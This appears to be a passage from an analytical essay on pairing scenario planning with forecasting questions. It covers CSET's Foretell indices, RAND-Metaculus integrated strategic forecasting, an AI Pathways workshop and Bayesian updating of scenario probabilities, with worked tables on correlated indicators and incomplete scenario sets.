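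They proposed replacing vague signs with clusters of forecasting questions, each precise enough that someone who knew the future could answer it without asking what it meant. Their example uses four RAND scenarios for China in 2050: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. Questions about the triumphant scenario included whether China would control the disputed island of Itu Aba by the end of 2020, and whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. Changes in the forecasts can give a warning before anything happens. If the probability that China takes the island rises from 10% to 20%, that is immediately useful to the US Navy, and if the forecasts in a whole cluster move the same way, the government may need to rethink its strategy.

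The growth question is very informative only if the answer is yes, which is unlikely. Suppose growth above 10% has a 5% chance in the triumphant scenario and a 0.1% chance in the others. Such growth would multiply the odds of the triumphant scenario by 50, while its absence would lower them by only about 5%. A good cluster therefore also needs questions whose likely answers would change the forecast.

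Choosing questions also involves a trade-off between accuracy and relevance. Scoblic and Tetlock acknowledge that even the best forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away. Questions about the next year are easier to forecast, but their answers may be weak evidence about 2050.

### Foretell and INFER

CSET tried a simplified version of the proposal on a platform called Foretell. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes three scenarios for 2025. In Tense Economic-Security Balance, the AI industry booms while tension between the United States and China rises. In Virtually Integrated, the industry booms and tension falls. In Domestic & Securitized, tension rises and the industry declines. The paper omits the fourth combination, in which both decline, because experts thought it unlikely.

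The researchers broke each scenario into predictors, such as rising tension, and chose measurable quantities for each predictor. About 1,000 registered forecasters could predict those quantities. To measure the departure from trend, the researchers took the gap between the crowd's forecast and a projection of the past trend, and divided it by the width of the projection's 95% interval. For example, the crowd expected trade between the two countries to be $142 billion below trend in 2021. The interval was $156 billion wide, so the departure was 0.9. The average departure for four measures of tension was 0.6.

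Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tension were the most likely. They chose not to calculate a score for each scenario, warning that this would magnify errors in the choice and weighting of predictors. The table nevertheless gives such scores, calculated by adding a predictor's departure when it moves in the direction the scenario implies and subtracting it when it moves the other way.

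| Predictor | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China tension | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Military investment in AI research | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Commercial investment in AI research | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Skilled migration | +0.3 | −0.3 | Not a predictor |
| Remote technology work | −5.2 | +5.2 | Not a predictor |
| Total | −4.3 | +4.3 | +1.0 |

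Because remote work surged in 2020, Virtually Integrated ranks far above the other two scenarios, although the researchers considered it the least likely. A departure from trend measures how surprising a change is, but comparing scenarios requires knowing how likely the change is in each, and the pandemic made more remote work likely in all three. By 2025 the AI industry was booming and relations between the two countries were tense, so Tense Economic-Security Balance was the closest match. This is some evidence for the researchers' judgement, but one outcome isn't enough to validate a method.

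CSET also checked the forecasts for the first 16 of these measures to resolve, and early results suggested that the crowd could tell when a quantity would depart from its trend. This check did not test the link between the forecasts and the scenarios. CSET reports that in January 2022 Foretell became part of INFER, a larger programme that gave US officials early warnings, probabilities and written reasons. RAND became a partner in 2024 and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The programme had closed by August 2026. Its archive lists 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 298 scored questions. The scores measure the crowd's accuracy, but not whether its forecasts improved anyone's judgement of a scenario.

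### Integrated strategic forecasting

RAND and Metaculus call their 2026 method integrated strategic forecasting. It involves project managers, subject experts, forecasters and the officials who will use the results. One example, generated with AI, is a map of questions about how the AI landscape will change now that agents have shipped as desktop products. The scenarios and questions below are invented to show how a team could work through that topic.

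The team first agrees on the scope, including the decision the work should inform, the deadline and the people affected. For example, a labour department might ask how much office work AI agents will do by the end of 2028, because "the AI landscape" is too broad.

Next, the team writes scenarios. In Helpers, agents do small tasks and people check every result. In Colleagues, agents do most routine office work under supervision. In Replacements, agents run whole office functions largely by themselves.

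The team then breaks the scenarios into drivers, which directly influence the outcome, and if necessary into narrower sub-drivers. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* uses the same framework, with signals at the lowest level. For each signal, the team writes a forecasting question with a date and a clear test, then keeps the questions with a high value of information. The forecasting map arranges the questions under their drivers, showing which parts of the problem have many questions and which have none.

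| Driver | Signal | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Banks trust agents with money | Will at least three of the ten largest US banks let agents make payments without human approval by 30 June 2027? |
| Security | Insurers fear large losses | Will any of the five largest US cyber insurers exclude damage by AI agents from its standard policy by 31 December 2027? |
| Demand for staff | Employers hire fewer assistants | Will US job postings for administrative assistants be at least 20% lower in June 2027 than in June 2026? |

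Forecasters answer the questions and explain their reasoning, and the team uses both to revise the scenarios. If an answer contradicts one of a scenario's main assumptions, the team re-examines the scenario and perhaps the whole breakdown. Finally, it briefs officials on the revised scenarios and starts again, ideally in time for the organisation's next planning round.

*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, RAND, 2026) recommends adding forecasting to the techniques that analysts already use instead of replacing them. That should make forecasting easier for agencies to adopt. But the tests of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) are a reason to check whether each existing technique helps before building on it.

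### The AI Pathways workshop

Metaculus had tried a similar combination in spring 2023, in a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had just called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, which differed in takeoff speed and in whether companies and countries would cooperate. The organisers linked takeoff speed to whether one actor or many would lead. Experts named developments that would push the world towards each scenario and ranked them. The organisers then looked for policies that could affect the top twenty or so, and wrote questions about them.

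The forecasts included a 68% chance that more than ten actors would be at the frontier of AI in 2030 without hardware policies, and a 51% chance with them. Metaculus defined the frontier as any training run that used at least a tenth of the computing power used to train the first transformative AI. The workshop had about 20 participants, but only five or six answered a typical question, and the organisers described the forecasts' resilience as low to moderate. In Directive 203's terms, the forecasts gave precise likelihoods with limited confidence.

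One group wrote a story for a scenario called Pause Perdures. In the story, OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025, terrorists use a similar model to blackmail politicians in 2026, and the scandal leads to a treaty against very large training runs. China is at least five years behind and joins the treaty partly to regain access to computing power. OpenAI did release GPT-5 in August 2025, but this is weak evidence for the story because the model would have appeared at about that time in most futures. By 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind the American ones, which is strong evidence against the story.

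### Updating the scenarios

To update scenario probabilities, a forecaster needs the probability of each scenario beforehand and the likelihood of the indicator in each scenario. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and divides by the total:

P(scenario | indicator) = P(scenario) × P(indicator | scenario) / P(indicator)

Suppose the team gives Helpers 25%, Colleagues 50% and Replacements 25%. The indicator is that three large banks let agents make payments without human approval.

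| | Helpers | Colleagues | Replacements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | 25% | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Likelihood of the indicator | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | |
| Product | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Probability if it happens | 11% | 44% | 44% | 100% |
| Probability if it doesn't | 36% | 55% | 9% | 100% |

The total is the indicator's overall probability, so the team's own figures imply a 45% chance that the banks will do this. If the crowd on a forecasting platform puts the chance at 60%, a team that trusts the crowd can average the last two rows with weights of 60% and 40%, which gives probabilities of about 21%, 48% and 30% for the three scenarios. This lets the team use a forecast to update the scenarios' probabilities before the event is decided.

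The team must not then count the same evidence twice. If the banks do allow such payments, the correct probabilities are still 11%, 44% and 44%. Applying the original likelihoods to the new figures of 21%, 48% and 30% would put Replacements too high, at 51%, because the crowd's forecast had already raised its probability in anticipation of the event.

### Correlated indicators

A similar error occurs when several indicators have a common cause. Suppose two more indicators have the same likelihoods of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and both happen. If all three are independent within each scenario, the probabilities become:

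| Indicators that have happened | Helpers | Colleagues | Replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 11% | 44% | 44% |
| Two | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| Three | 1% | 20% | 79% |

But perhaps one software company sold the same payment system to banks, insurers and retailers, and each indicator records one group of its customers. If the second and third indicators always follow from the first, they add no information, and the probability of Replacements should stay at 44%. A team using a large map can therefore become very confident because of a single fact. The metrics for scoring AI 2027 had the same weakness.

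The remedy is to estimate each new likelihood assuming that the earlier indicators have happened. If the second indicator then has a chance of 0.7 in Helpers, 0.8 in Colleagues and 0.9 in Replacements, the probability of Replacements rises only from 44% to 48%. Scoblic and Tetlock recommend a diverse cluster of questions for a related reason, comparing it to a portfolio of uncorrelated investments. Diversity helps, but the answers to seemingly varied questions, such as those about banks and insurers, can still depend on the same supplier.

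### When none of the scenarios is true

Bayes' rule divides the probability among the listed scenarios, so their probabilities always total 100%, even if the evidence fits none of them. For example, every major maker of operating systems might withdraw its desktop agents after a cyberattack. If this had a likelihood of 0.001 in Helpers, 0.002 in Colleagues and 0.004 in Replacements, the likelihoods would be in the same proportions as before, and the update would again give 11%, 44% and 44%. The table would show a 44% chance of Replacements even though the agents had just been withdrawn.

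The withdrawal had a total probability of only about 0.2% under the three scenarios, which is a warning that the set may be incomplete. If the team had set aside 5% for "something else" and given the withdrawal a likelihood of 0.3 under it, the probability of "something else" would rise to 88%. The team should then stop updating and write new scenarios.

The 0.3 is hard to justify because nobody can say exactly what an undescribed future would involve. A rough figure is still better than none, because leaving the category out effectively gives it a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. The team is also likely to set the probability too low, because people tend to underestimate possibilities they haven't spelled out.

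### Tests of the combination

No published study appears to have compared the combined method with scenarios alone or forecasts alone. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) reports the closest experiment, in which people recommended a strategy for managing a fishery. One group used a decision tool with scenarios, another used a version with forecasts, and no group had both. The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that performed well across the whole range of uncertainty, largely because it paid more attention to the worst cases. This doesn't necessarily show that the scenario group made better decisions, since a cautious strategy is not always the best one if the worst cases are very unlikely.

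The refugee study that Fildes cited gives some idea of how accurate the claims in a scenario are. In *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis*, Wicke, Dhami and colleagues (2019) asked 40 Turkish students what might follow if Turkey banned Syrian refugees. The students were not asked for forecasts, but their first scenarios contained up to 17 each, and on average 45% of these came true within six months. That figure is hard to judge because the students did not say how likely they thought each claim was, and no comparison group made forecasts without scenarios.

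A proper test could randomly assign analysts to work with scenarios, with forecasting questions, or with both. All three groups would give probabilities for the same events over the next year, including some that were not on any map, and decide how to spend the same budget. If the combined group forecast no better than the group with questions alone, the scenarios would be worth the effort only if they led to better spending decisions. A fourth group could use both and also calculate its updates with Bayes' rule, to show whether the calculation improves on the team's overall impression.
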